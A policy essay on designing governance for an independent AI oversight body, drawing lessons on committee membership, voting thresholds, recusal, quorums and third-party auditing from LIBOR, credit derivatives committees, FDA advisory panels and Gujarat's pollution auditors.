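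The majority rule addresses a fault that regulators had found in EURIBOR. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reports that two EU authorities thought EURIBOR's steering committee was not independent enough because most of its members came from the panel banks.

The regulation also bars people sanctioned for financial misconduct. The bar evidently applies to the person and not the employer, since an employee of UBS, one of the banks penalised over LIBOR, was still on the committee in 2023. Representatives of the administrator's board may attend only as non-voting guests. Yet a non-executive director of IBA was still chairing the LIBOR committee in July 2023, more than four years after the rule took effect, which is hard to reconcile with it unless "representatives" excludes independent directors. The Swap Rate committee avoids the problem by excluding all board members.

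European law places the committee inside the administrator's organisation. The Commission reasoned that a wholly separate committee might not appreciate how its decisions could harm the administrator's business. The committee can therefore challenge the board but not overrule it. If the board goes against a recommendation, the committee must record this in its minutes.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025), which applies from January 2026, leaves these duties intact, removing only two passages about minor benchmarks from Article 5. It narrows the rules to cover mainly critical benchmarks, certain climate benchmarks, and those that are "significant", usually because at least €50 billion of contracts and funds depend on them. The legislators had concluded that the old rules overburdened administrators of small benchmarks. An AI body might likewise reserve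 full committee review for the figures that regulators, insurers or investors use.

### Eligibility rules for an AI body

AI developers need outside scrutiny partly because many have said little about their internal scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies and gave seven of them zero for the role of internal audit. The scores cover written commitments, so some companies may do more, but a committee could not assume that they do.

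The EU regulation requires the members to have the necessary expertise as a group. An AI committee would need people who have run model evaluations, a statistician, an auditor and someone with experience in computer security. If every member had to be an expert on frontier models, most candidates would have worked for the developers, and few could claim to be independent.

Independent members should have no current job or consultancy with a developer. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would exclude from the panel's expert committee anyone whom industry or government currently employs or pays significant consulting fees, but not former employees. An oversight body should be stricter, because former employees may still own shares. A researcher with shares in a private developer may be unable to sell them until the company goes public, and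 gains if flattering figures raise the price then. The body should therefore also exclude anyone with shares or options in a developer that submits data, or in a company that owns a large part of one. It can make an exception for broad index funds, since otherwise almost nobody with a pension would qualify.

Research funding from developers needs a limit as well as disclosure. The committee might require that no single developer has supplied more than a tenth of a member's research budget over the past three years, though the exact limit is a matter of judgement. The calculation would count free computing time and model access at market value, because a developer can withdraw them quickly and a laboratory that studies frontier models may have no substitute.

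The ICE lists show why a cooling-off period matters. The Swap Rate committee of 2024–25 had four independent members. *ICE Swap Rate Oversight Committee*, ICE Benchmark Administration's list from 2018–19, shows that two of them had sat on the same committee for a brokers' association and a trading-venue operator. A third declared a directorship at J.P. Morgan Securities. Only the chair had no such history or interest on either list. This doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, and people do become independent when they leave a job, but the EU regulation sets no waiting period. In AI, two years would probably be long enough for most loyalties and job prospects to fade. A longer wait would be a bigger drawback than in banking, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly.

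Members may need security clearance to read some safety data, such as results on biological weapons. If every member needed clearance, a government could keep out a critic by refusing or delaying that person's clearance. It is safer to require clearance only for a small subgroup that reads the classified results and tells the full committee whether the company's conclusion follows from them.

Members could serve staggered three-year terms, renewable once, so that no single round of appointments replaces most of the committee. Removing a member should require a stated cause, such as repeated absence, a leak or an undisclosed interest, and someone other than the administrator should decide.

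| Candidate | Useful for | Main problem | Suitable seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Knowing how the company produced a figure | Employer gains from weak rules, and they often own shares | Submitter |
| Evaluators paid by developers | Practical experience of testing models | Fees and access depend on developers | Voting, if developers supply little of their income |
| Academics with grants | Research methods and statistics | Grants, computing time, consultancy | Independent, below the funding limit |
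| Cloud providers with shares in developers | Computing records | Gain when the developer does | Counted as a developer |
| Insurers and other users | Needing figures that are accurate | May also buy from or sell to developers | Voting |
| Public-interest members | No commercial stake | Limited technical staff, and donors with strong views | Independent, paid by the body |
| Government observers | Legal powers and clearance | Might later have to judge decisions they took part in | Observer |

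### A committee of eleven

Suppose an AI body gives votes to three developers, two evaluators, two academics, one cloud provider, one user and two public-interest members. With eleven votes in total, a proposal needs eight to pass under a two-thirds rule and six under a simple majority.

| Rule | Votes needed | Allies the developers need to pass a proposal | Allies they need to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
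| Two-thirds | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Simple majority | 6 | 3 | 3 |

To block a proposal, the three developers need one ally under the two-thirds rule and three under a simple majority. If each of the other eight members has a 10 per cent chance of siding with them, independently of the rest, the developers can block 57 per cent of proposals under the two-thirds rule (1 − 0.9⁸) and about 4 per cent under a simple majority. A cloud provider that owns part of a developer is unlikely to be so independent. If it always voted with the developers, they could block every proposal under the two-thirds rule and about 15 per cent under a simple majority.

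Absences make the two-thirds rule weaker still. A proposal that the developers oppose needs the votes of all eight members who do not work for developers, so if one of the eight is ill or withdraws because of a conflict of interest, the developers can block it without an ally. Requiring two thirds of the votes cast, rather than of all members, would help, because the developers could then block a proposal alone only if at least three of the eight were absent.

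The committee could also fail the European test, which would allow members with conflicts at most five of the eleven seats. The developers and the cloud provider already hold four. If both evaluators earn their living from developers, the total is six. Two academics with large company grants would raise it to eight, leaving only the user and the public-interest members without conflicts. A committee that looks balanced by job title may have a large majority with a financial interest in the firms it oversees. Appointing one evaluator with no income from developers would bring the total down to five, if the academics met the funding limit.

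A two-thirds rule makes it harder for developers to loosen a definition, because they need five allies, but it also makes it harder for other members to order an audit. The committee could instead require two thirds to loosen a definition or excuse a firm from reporting, and a simple majority to tighten a definition or order an audit. Members would sometimes disagree about which kind of change they were voting on, so the committee could by default treat any change that reduces what firms must report as a loosening.

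### Whether developers should vote

The main argument for giving developers votes is their knowledge. A developer's engineer may see at once that a proposed figure would count the same agent action twice, or that a company could evade a rule by splitting a training run in two. Voting members may also be more willing to accept decisions that go against them, which matters if companies are free to leave the body. And because developers compete, one may be willing to vote for an audit of another.

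Rivalry between developers is less useful on questions where they share an interest. Every developer saves money if audits are rare and looks better if the definition of an incident is narrow. The British Bankers' Association had plenty of expertise on its LIBOR committee but did not examine the banks' controls. Developers can also explain why an action was counted twice without voting on the remedy.

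Non-voting seats would keep developers' knowledge available to the committee. The EU regulation already gives such seats to people who produce a benchmark, so that the committee can use their knowledge without giving the administrator undue influence. But developers could still influence decisions without voting, because other members may defer to them if only the developers understand a proposal. Developers may also learn how closely the committee is watching their competitors. The body could limit both problems by asking developers for written objections, publishing them with its replies, and sending the developers out before it discusses an individual firm.

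Removing the developers' votes would not be enough. In the example, eight voting members would remain, and a two-thirds majority would take six votes. The cloud provider and the two evaluators could together block a proposal. Under a simple majority of five, they would need a fourth vote to block it. The financial rules for evaluators, academics and cloud providers therefore matter about as much as the decision on developers.

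Morse and colleagues would give companies no seats on their expert committee. A separate industry advisory council would comment on drafts and could add a footnote to the annual report if its members were unanimous. Up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group of 15 to 20. This protects the experts' independence while giving them regular contact with companies. However, the design is for a panel that assesses scientific evidence, much of which is public. An oversight body needs internal records that only the companies have, so losing their cooperation would harm it more than it would harm such a panel.

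Financial benchmarks have mostly kept submitters on the committee alongside other members. *Oversight Committee*, published by EURIBOR's administrator, EMMI, describes a committee of at least ten people who serve in a personal capacity. EMMI publishes which of them have links to panel banks and how many terms they have served. The Czech Financial Benchmark Facility's *PRIBOR Oversight Committee ToR* (2021) describes a committee for the Czech interbank rate made up of independent experts, panel banks and the administrator, with the central bank invited to observe. These arrangements show that a mixed committee can function, but not that it produces more honest figures than one without submitters. They also operate under laws that require administrators to maintain oversight.

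For AI, giving developers seats without votes seems the better starting point. Giving them votes would be a reasonable concession if they refused to supply data otherwise, provided that developers and members who depend on them together held too few votes to block a proposal. On a committee of eleven with a two-thirds rule, they could hold at most three votes.

### How capture would show

Capture means that an overseer has come to serve the firms it oversees. The minutes of its meetings are one place to look for signs of this. ICE Benchmark Administration's *Public Minutes of a Meeting of the LIBOR Oversight Committee* (2020) record no votes, dissent or new conflicts of interest. They record that one bank had misinterpreted the rule for combining trades and had since corrected its model, and that another had not adopted the rule because of the work involved. The administrator said that the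 published rate would have been unaffected. The minutes name neither bank and give no deadline for the second. Either a well-run committee or a captured one could have published these minutes. An AI body should publish votes by type of seat, reasons for dissent, the deadline for each correction and the name of any firm that misses its deadline.

Turnover can be misleading unless readers follow individual members. In November 2022, the public minutes of ICE Benchmark Administration's (IBA) LIBOR committee listed two members as "Independent" and two others under the names of trade associations. The July 2023 minutes listed all four as independent, so the number had doubled without anyone new joining. Later that year, IBA set up a smaller committee for the remaining "synthetic" rates. IBA's *"Synthetic" LIBOR Oversight Committee* lists three independent members and two IBA employees, and all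 three independents had earlier represented trade associations on the LIBOR committee. An AI body should publish each member's previous seats and employers, and where members go when they leave. If critics rarely get a second term, or several members move to developers soon after leaving, the appointment rules are probably failing.

A committee's decisions are harder to disguise. Suppose that it makes 20 contested changes to its definitions, and 17 of them improve the developers' figures. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 800 times. This would not prove that the developers had captured the committee, since the early definitions may have been too strict, but the committee ought to have a written reason for each change. Outsiders should also look at how often the committee refuses developers' requests and how long it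 takes to act on suspicious figures. A committee that has never refused a request may have received only reasonable ones, but that becomes hard to believe after several years.

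## Handling members' conflicts of interest

Eligibility rules can keep out people with large stakes in the AI industry, but most of the remaining members will still have dealings with at least one developer. Recusal lets the committee keep an academic who has a small grant from one company, because she can still judge the other companies' figures. She withdraws only from matters involving the company that funds her, and for those she does not receive the papers, join the discussion or vote.

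### From declaration to withdrawal

Committee members at ICE Benchmark Administration sign a letter of appointment in which they agree to promptly tell the chair or one of the company's directors about any other position or arrangement that might conflict with the committee's work. The company publishes each member's declaration with its date.

The published declarations are brief. In ICE Benchmark Administration's Swap Rate register, whose latest entry dates from February 2026, five of the nine people declared "None", including the chief operating officer for interest rates at BNP Paribas. According to a footnote, members' employers may use the benchmark, supply data for it or have a commercial interest in it. In its LIBOR register for 2018–19, the representatives of Barclays and UBS also declared "None", although both banks submitted data. Their answers were probably correct, because the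 form covered "other" interests and employers were already named in another column. But the register didn't show how much either bank stood to gain from a change to LIBOR.

An AI body's form should ask about the employer's interests as well as the member's own, and should give amounts in bands, such as under $10,000 or over $100,000. The oldest entry on the Swap Rate register was about ten months older than the newest. That gap is too long for AI, where a private company's shares can multiply in value within a year, so members should update their entries every quarter. The body could also ask each developer for a list of its payments to members and their employers, and check it against the register. One grant missing from a member's form may be an oversight, but several would suggest the register is unreliable.

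Members declare conflicts again at each meeting. The chair of the Swap Rate committee opens by asking about conflicts that arise from the agenda. A member who has one must say so at once, take no part in the discussion or decision on that item, and confirm the conflict in writing afterwards. The member has probably read the papers before the meeting, because staff generally send them out at least a week ahead.

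The Hogg Tendering Advisory Committee, which chose LIBOR's new administrator, had a stricter rule. The Treasury and the Financial Services Authority appointed its six to eight members from the public authorities and from senior figures in banking and markets. Under its terms of reference, members would, where appropriate, withdraw from discussions and receive no further written materials in areas where a conflict "may actually or potentially exist". The committee was comparing rival bids, so a member close to one bidder could have helped that bidder just by reading a competitor's bid. A secretariat from the Treasury and the regulator kept the register.

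A file on an AI developer is at least as sensitive as a bid. It might contain unreleased test results and an auditor's notes on what to examine next, and a developer whose employee saw those notes would know which records to clean up. The Hogg rule covered only *further* materials, not papers a member had already read. The secretariat should therefore compare the agenda with the register before it sends anything. It should also avoid using a developer's own model to summarise a file on that developer, for much the same reason that Claude's ratings of Claude's work needed checking.

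Some interests are too small to justify withdrawal. Suppose a finding against developer A would cut the value of its shares by 5 per cent. An employee with $2 million of those shares would lose $100,000. Another member has $100,000 in an index fund that keeps 2 per cent of its money in a cloud provider, and a tenth of the provider's value comes from its stake in A. This member has $200 of exposure to A and would lose $10. The committee can set a threshold that separates these two people, but it will also need a rule for interests that have no dollar value, such as a job application or a close friendship.

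The oversight body needs someone to decide whether a member's interest is material. On the Swap Rate committee, the chair decides whether a member may vote, although the terms of reference give that duty to the committee as a whole. The chair can also refer a lasting conflict to the nominating committee, which considers whether the member should resign. The published procedures do not specify what happens if the chair and the committee disagree, or who rules on the chair's own interests. A committee vote would work poorly in AI because several members may depend on the same developer and would have reason to excuse one another. A lawyer employed by the body could instead rule on every member, including the chair, and treat doubtful cases as conflicts.

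Finally, the minutes should record which members withdrew from each item, what kind of interest they had, and whether they had already received the papers. Outsiders could then compare withdrawals with the register. If half the members have ties to developers and nobody withdraws for a year, the withdrawal rule is probably not working.

One good reason to leave out the details of a conflict is that the conflict might itself be a secret that moves prices, such as an unannounced takeover. The *Charter for the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee* (2026) from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for derivatives, tells a member with a conflict to leave the meeting without explaining it. An AI body could let the member explain the conflict to the lawyer alone and publish the reason once the secret is out.

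### A committee whose members have money at stake

Recusal works poorly when nearly every qualified member has a stake. The buyer of a credit default swap receives a payment if a named company or government suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy. Buyers and sellers used to settle each contract between themselves and sometimes disagreed about whether the event had happened. Since 2009, five regional Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have decided the question for everyone who uses the standard contract.

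The voting members are banks and investment firms that trade these swaps. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers and three investment firms with votes in four of the five regions. A member that has sold protection on a company may therefore help decide whether it has to pay out on that protection. The legal scholar Dan Awrey, quoted in Linklaters' *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), warned that dealers might "vote their book" or trade favours from one decision to the next.

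Several safeguards are meant to prevent this. Only lawyers, not traders, take part, according to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025). In 2016 the committees voted to require every member firm to have written procedures on who makes the decisions and how the firm manages conflicts (ISDA, 2016). The most important decisions need at least 80 per cent of the votes cast, or nine of eleven. If a vote falls short, three independent experts hear written and oral arguments and make a binding decision.

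The last two safeguards work together. Three of the eleven members can block a decision, but this only delays it and gives them a hearing before outsiders. A minority could also block a decision on the AI committee with a two-thirds rule, but there a blocked proposal fails, which favors whoever gains from the status quo.

Routine recusal would work badly for these committees. If every firm with a position withdrew, few votes might be left, all from the firms that trade the swaps least. Recusal is also hard to combine with the walls that firms build between their lawyers and traders. A lawyer who does not know the firm's position cannot declare it, and finding out would defeat the purpose of the wall.

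Linklaters, a law firm that ISDA hired to review the committees, found a broad consensus that their decisions had generally been right, though nine of the organisations it consulted were members. The committees are also quick, having answered about 57 per cent of 142 questions over five years within 30 days. But Linklaters did not compare votes with trading positions, so its review cannot rule out that money influenced some votes. Most of the regulators Linklaters spoke to named conflicts of interest as their main concern. Some people told the firm that members were reluctant to cast a minority vote, because market participants had criticised dissenters or accused them of voting for their own profit. This reluctance weakens the committees' outside review process, which starts only when enough members dissent and had been used just four times. Simon Firth, who led the Linklaters review, says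 in IFR's *Lawyers welcome CDS panel proposals* that the process is also rarely used because members must first hold a full debate and a vote.

Linklaters proposed that a simple majority should be able to send a question directly to an independent panel. It also proposed adding up to three independent voting members, perhaps retired judges, reasoning that three voting together could block an 80 per cent majority. But at the size Linklaters recommended, with eight dealers and four other firms, the twelve firms would have exactly 80 per cent of the fifteen votes and could win without any independents. Four independents could block them, or three if only eleven firms were voting.

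Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review of the functioning of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) reports that the proposals had broad support among the 50 market participants who answered a consultation. The industry has since gone further. A separate body, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, now writes the rules. In October 2025 it voted to seek a new administrator on the premise that market participants would generally stop making the decisions, according to its minutes (2025). ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence had won the contract and would work towards a "non-market-participant decision-making body". The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) had also sought comment on a rule that would let the determinations committees publish fuller reasons.

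The tender also created a conflict of interest, because S&P Global had a seat on the governance committee. The members kept infrastructure firms like S&P Global out of the group that wrote the selection criteria. In February 2026, after the bids had arrived, the members did not discuss the details because such firms were present (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2026). This followed the principle of the Hogg rule. However, S&P Global's representative had attended the October meeting where the committee debated the tender's scope, and the minutes do not record anyone leaving.

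### Whether disclosure and recusal change behaviour

Members of the determinations committees told Linklaters that they trusted their own conflict procedures. Experiments and voting records are better evidence of how well such procedures work.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Each volunteer received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimate was high, and only some of the volunteers they advised knew about the conflict.

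| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, and their estimates still rose by $1.33. Disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the estimators'. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and that they also exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

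The experiment used small sums and strangers who had no reputation to protect. Committee members work with the same colleagues repeatedly, and those colleagues can check their claims against the file. Disclosure may therefore do less harm on a committee than it did in the laboratory, but the result is still a good reason not to let members argue a case after declaring a conflict of interest in it.

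Votes by outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are closer to committee work. The agency asks panels of experts whether to approve a drug, and some of the experts have consulted for the drug's maker or a competitor. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1 per cent of members were recused. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and excluding everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the result of any meeting in the study.

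*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a larger study, found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011. Advisers whose only financial ties were to the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favour, compared with advisers who had no ties. Those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. If an adviser without ties votes for a drug 60 per cent of the time, these ratios correspond to about 69 and 88 per cent. Advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from those without ties.

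The money may not have caused the votes, since a company might hire experts who already like its products. This matters less for a committee, because the company's side gains votes either way. The FDA had already screened the advisers, so we can't tell from the studies how people with larger conflicts would have voted. For an AI body, Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the type of tie matters. An evaluator whose only client is developer A is a bigger worry than an academic with small grants from A and two of its rivals. If an AI committee often decides by one or two votes, conflicts are also more likely to change its decisions than they were at the FDA.

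### A file on developer A

Suppose the eleven-member committee receives an audit report claiming that developer A left failed tests out of its figures. Four members with ties to the developer withdraw: its employee, an evaluator it pays, an academic who has a grant from it, and the cloud provider, which holds its shares. The remaining seven are two employees of rival developers, one evaluator, one academic, one user and two public-interest members.

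If the rules set a quorum of eight, the seven remaining members cannot decide anything. If the rules require two thirds of all eleven members, which is eight votes, the seven cannot order a correction even if they all agree. In either case, A avoids a correction although every member has behaved properly. A could even protect itself by funding more members, since each new grant would remove another vote. A member who accepts money from A after the file opens should therefore lose the seat, so that the body can fill it.

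Recusals can leave the credit derivatives governance committee without a quorum. Its ISDA charter counts a recused member as absent and requires 80 per cent of the banks and 80 per cent of the investment firms to be present. Four of the original five investment firms had to be present, so two recusals among them would have prevented a vote. In February 2026 the committee voted to add two more investment firms. With seven, five must be present (80 per cent is 5.6, rounded down), so it would take three recusals among them to prevent a vote.

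ICE keeps its committees working despite members' conflicts by setting low quorums. The Swap Rate committee needs three members, one of whom must come from the administrator's legal representative in the EU, but the quorum still stands if a conflict bars that member from voting. ICE Benchmark Administration's *LIBOR Oversight Committee Terms of Reference* set a quorum of two for the committee that oversaw synthetic LIBOR. Low quorums leave serious decisions to very few people, and an AI body has three better options.

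| Remedy | Effect on the file on A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates | A single alternate without ties to A restores the quorum of eight | A substitute from the same employer has the same conflict |
| Quorum counted over members without a conflict | Six of the seven must attend, and four votes can decide | Each further recusal leaves the decision to fewer people |
| Standing independent panel | Three or five outsiders decide, whoever has withdrawn from the committee | Cost, availability and limited technical knowledge |

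Alternates take little effort to arrange, but the body has to choose them with conflicts of interest in mind. The Swap Rate rules allow alternates but contain no separate rule for an alternate's own interests. An AI body could name alternates from different institutions in advance. If the evaluator and the academic each had one, and each alternate had an even chance of also having ties to A, at least one would be free to sit three times out of four. However, the alternates would need to follow the committee's work between cases, or they would arrive knowing little about it.

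Counting the quorum over unconflicted members keeps the original proportion. Eight of eleven is about 73 per cent, so if seven members are unconflicted, the quorum is six after rounding up. The committee would also have to count its majorities over the members who can vote. It needs a minimum attendance too, perhaps five members, below which the case goes elsewhere.

An independent panel costs more. Its members must have no ties to any developer and be willing to act at short notice, and at least one must understand model evaluations. IFR quotes Paul Allan, a lawyer at A&O Shearman, on hiring retired English judges for the credit committees: "It is not that easy or cheap, frankly". Firth was more optimistic, particularly if lawyers prepared the material for the panel. In AI, people with both the expertise and no ties would probably be even harder to find. But the body would have to screen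 a panel of three or five only once, rather than for every file.

How a case reaches the panel matters as much as who sits on it. At the determinations committees, a case goes to the panel only after a failed vote, and almost none got there. In February 2026 the governance committee discussed letting members refer a case directly, partly because the existing process had become expensive and adversarial. One person whom Linklaters consulted feared that members would use this right to avoid difficult questions. Linklaters replied that it should not matter who decides, as long as the decision is right and prompt. The reply is convincing for a single case, but a committee that referred every case would add expense without deciding anything.

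For AI, a fixed trigger would be safer than a vote, because members who depend on developers could vote to keep a case away from the panel. The committee could handle extensions and small corrections with the reduced quorum. The panel would automatically take any accusation that could lead to a public finding or a penalty, and any case in which more than a third of the members have withdrawn. The file on A would go to the panel under either rule.

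### Whether A's rivals should judge A

The seven remaining members include employees of developers B and C. These employees have no ties to A, so they would have nothing to declare on an ordinary conflict form. But a finding against A may lead customers and investors to leave it, and some will go to B or C. The employees may also own shares in B or C, which would then rise in value.

Suppose a finding against A needs four of the seven votes, and each of the five members other than B and C independently has a 30 per cent chance of voting against A. If B and C always vote against A, only two more votes are needed, and the chance of a finding is 47 per cent. If B and C withdraw, a finding needs three of the remaining five votes, and the chance falls to 16 per cent on the same evidence.

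Rivals might also be too lenient. B and C know that the committee may examine them next, and that a strict reading of the rules in A's case would then apply to them. If they always voted to clear A, the chance of a finding against A would be about 3 per cent. This leniency is another form of the traded favours that Awrey worries about, and it would be hard to detect because each vote could look reasonable by itself.

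The argument for keeping the members from B and C is again that they have useful knowledge. An engineer at B may know that leaving out a failed run is normal when a machine crashes. But B and C can supply this knowledge in writing, with a right of reply for A. Their members would then never need to see A's confidential records, which competition law might forbid anyway. They should withdraw from any decision about a named competitor. If developers have seats without votes from the start, most of this problem disappears, because three of the eight voting members have ties to A and the other five can still vote.

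It is harder to say how far the rule should extend. The remaining evaluator might be paid by B, and the remaining academic might have a grant from C. If both also withdrew, only the user and the two public-interest members would be left. A sensible limit is to exclude rivals' employees and shareholders, and anyone who earns a substantial income from just one rival, but to let members with small ties to several developers stay if they declare them. Pham-Kanter's finding on advisers with ties to both sides gives this some support. But an evaluator who works for every developer may still be biased towards the industry, preferring light rules for all of them even with no reason to favour A over B.

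Recusal cannot help with that kind of interest. If everyone who might gain from a narrower definition of an incident had to recuse themselves, only three or four people would remain to write it. For general rules, protection has to come from who sits on the committee and how many votes they hold.

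## Auditing the firms that submit

The file on developer A began when an auditor found that the developer's figures left out failed tests. Nobody systematically audited the figures that banks submitted for LIBOR until after the scandal. European legislators and the new administrator then set rules for how banks had to prepare their figures and who had to check them.

### The duties of a LIBOR bank

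By 2022 only 15 banks still submitted rates, all for US dollars. ICE Benchmark Administration's *USD LIBOR Code of Conduct* (2022) required each bank to name everyone involved in its submissions, with each person's role and reporting line, and to notify the administrator of new submitters. Before appointing someone, the bank had to check the person's identity, qualifications and reputation, including any earlier exclusion from a benchmark for misconduct. Annex I to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), the EU's law on benchmarks, also required submitters and their direct managers to confirm in writing that they had read the code and would comply with it.

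For every submission, the bank kept a record of the data it had used and left out, any use of judgement, the checks it had made, and what the submitter and the checkers had told each other. It kept most of these records for at least five years. In 2007, colleagues on a conference call pushed Barclays's submitter into lowering a submission from 5.50 to 5.30 per cent, and investigators had to reconstruct the episode years later. Under the code, the bank would have had to write down its reason for the change that day.

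The bank also had to keep submitters away from people who could gain from the rate. Submitters sat out of earshot of derivatives traders, and their pay could not depend on what the traders earned. A second person reviewed each figure before the bank submitted it. If the figure came from a department that also traded or sold, an independent compliance team then reviewed it too, and internal auditors regularly tested both checks. Compliance staff visited the submitters' floor at least once a month. They also looked for trades that the bank had reversed after submitting, since it might have made those trades only to justify its figure.

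An AI code could copy most of this. The staff who score a test for dangerous abilities should not report to the manager responsible for launching the model, or earn a bonus that depends on the launch date. Engineers could make a monitor stricter for the reporting month and relax it the week after, which would be the AI counterpart of a reversed trade. To catch this, the code could require developers to log every change to a monitor's settings, including changes outside the reporting period.

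An outside auditor examined each bank's data and its compliance with the code every two years. The oversight committee could order another audit of a bank between these if it was "dissatisfied with any aspects of its conduct" (Annex I). This is a strong power because the committee didn't have to prove misconduct first. An AI committee would need it too, since the purpose of an audit is usually to find that proof.

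The code was weaker on what happened after an audit, because it let senior people at the bank decide whether to tell the administrator about significant problems the auditor had found. The chapter on audits also had no rule about who chose the auditor, so the bank presumably did. An AI auditor should send its report to the developer and the administrator on the same day.

The administrator also needs to be audited. Annex I required an outside auditor to check every two years that the administrator followed its published method and the law. ICE Benchmark Administration's *LIBOR Benchmark statement* gives a stricter rule of at least once a year for critical benchmarks. The submitters still need separate audits, because if every bank had submitted a false 5.30 and the administrator had averaged the figures correctly, the administrator would have passed. An AI body should use different firms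 to audit the developers and the administrator, since a firm that checks developers on the administrator's behalf would otherwise be reviewing part of its own work.

### Results that others can rerun

Companies that build AI hardware and software already submit some figures to a shared body, the MLCommons consortium. Its MLPerf tests measure how fast computers train and run AI models. The test rules provide for a review committee, compliance tests, and source code that lets others replicate a result. *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, also from MLCommons, requires a company that publicizes a result it did not submit for review to disclose that the result is unverified.

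An AI oversight body could use the same rule without any legal powers, as long as it controlled the use of its measures' names. A developer could still announce its own count of safety incidents, but would have to mark it "unverified" if it used the body's name for the measure. Customers and journalists would then know which figures someone had checked.

Replication works for speed tests because anyone with the same code and similar machines can run them again. It would also work for many public tests of AI models. Replication can't confirm that a monitor blocked 21,000 actions in August, because nobody can repeat that month's events. To check figures like that, an auditor has to inspect the company's records, and the result depends on the auditor's honesty.

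### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure water and air pollution. The auditor then reported to the factory and the state's pollution board.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

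Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the board. They took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and randomly chose 233 to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
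- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

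Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

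| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, as auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in the same range, as the colleges measured them | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with the colleges, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. The improvement can't be due to better audit firms, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

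About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave a factory slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

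Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped just as the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised when the payments started. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one, reported that the board was changing its regulations to make audits independent.

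### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

An auditor hired by an AI developer has the same reason to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" But the market for AI audits is very different, so each part of the Gujarat package would need some changes.

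Random assignment was easy with about 40 audit firms, but if only three qualified auditors have no ties to developer A, A has a one-in-three chance of getting the one it would have picked anyway. Assignment is still worthwhile, because A can't dismiss the auditor for a bad report. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn about the client, as in financial auditing. This applies to AI, where an auditor may need months to understand a developer's logs. With a single three-year term, the auditor would have time to learn and wouldn't be influenced by the hope of renewal.

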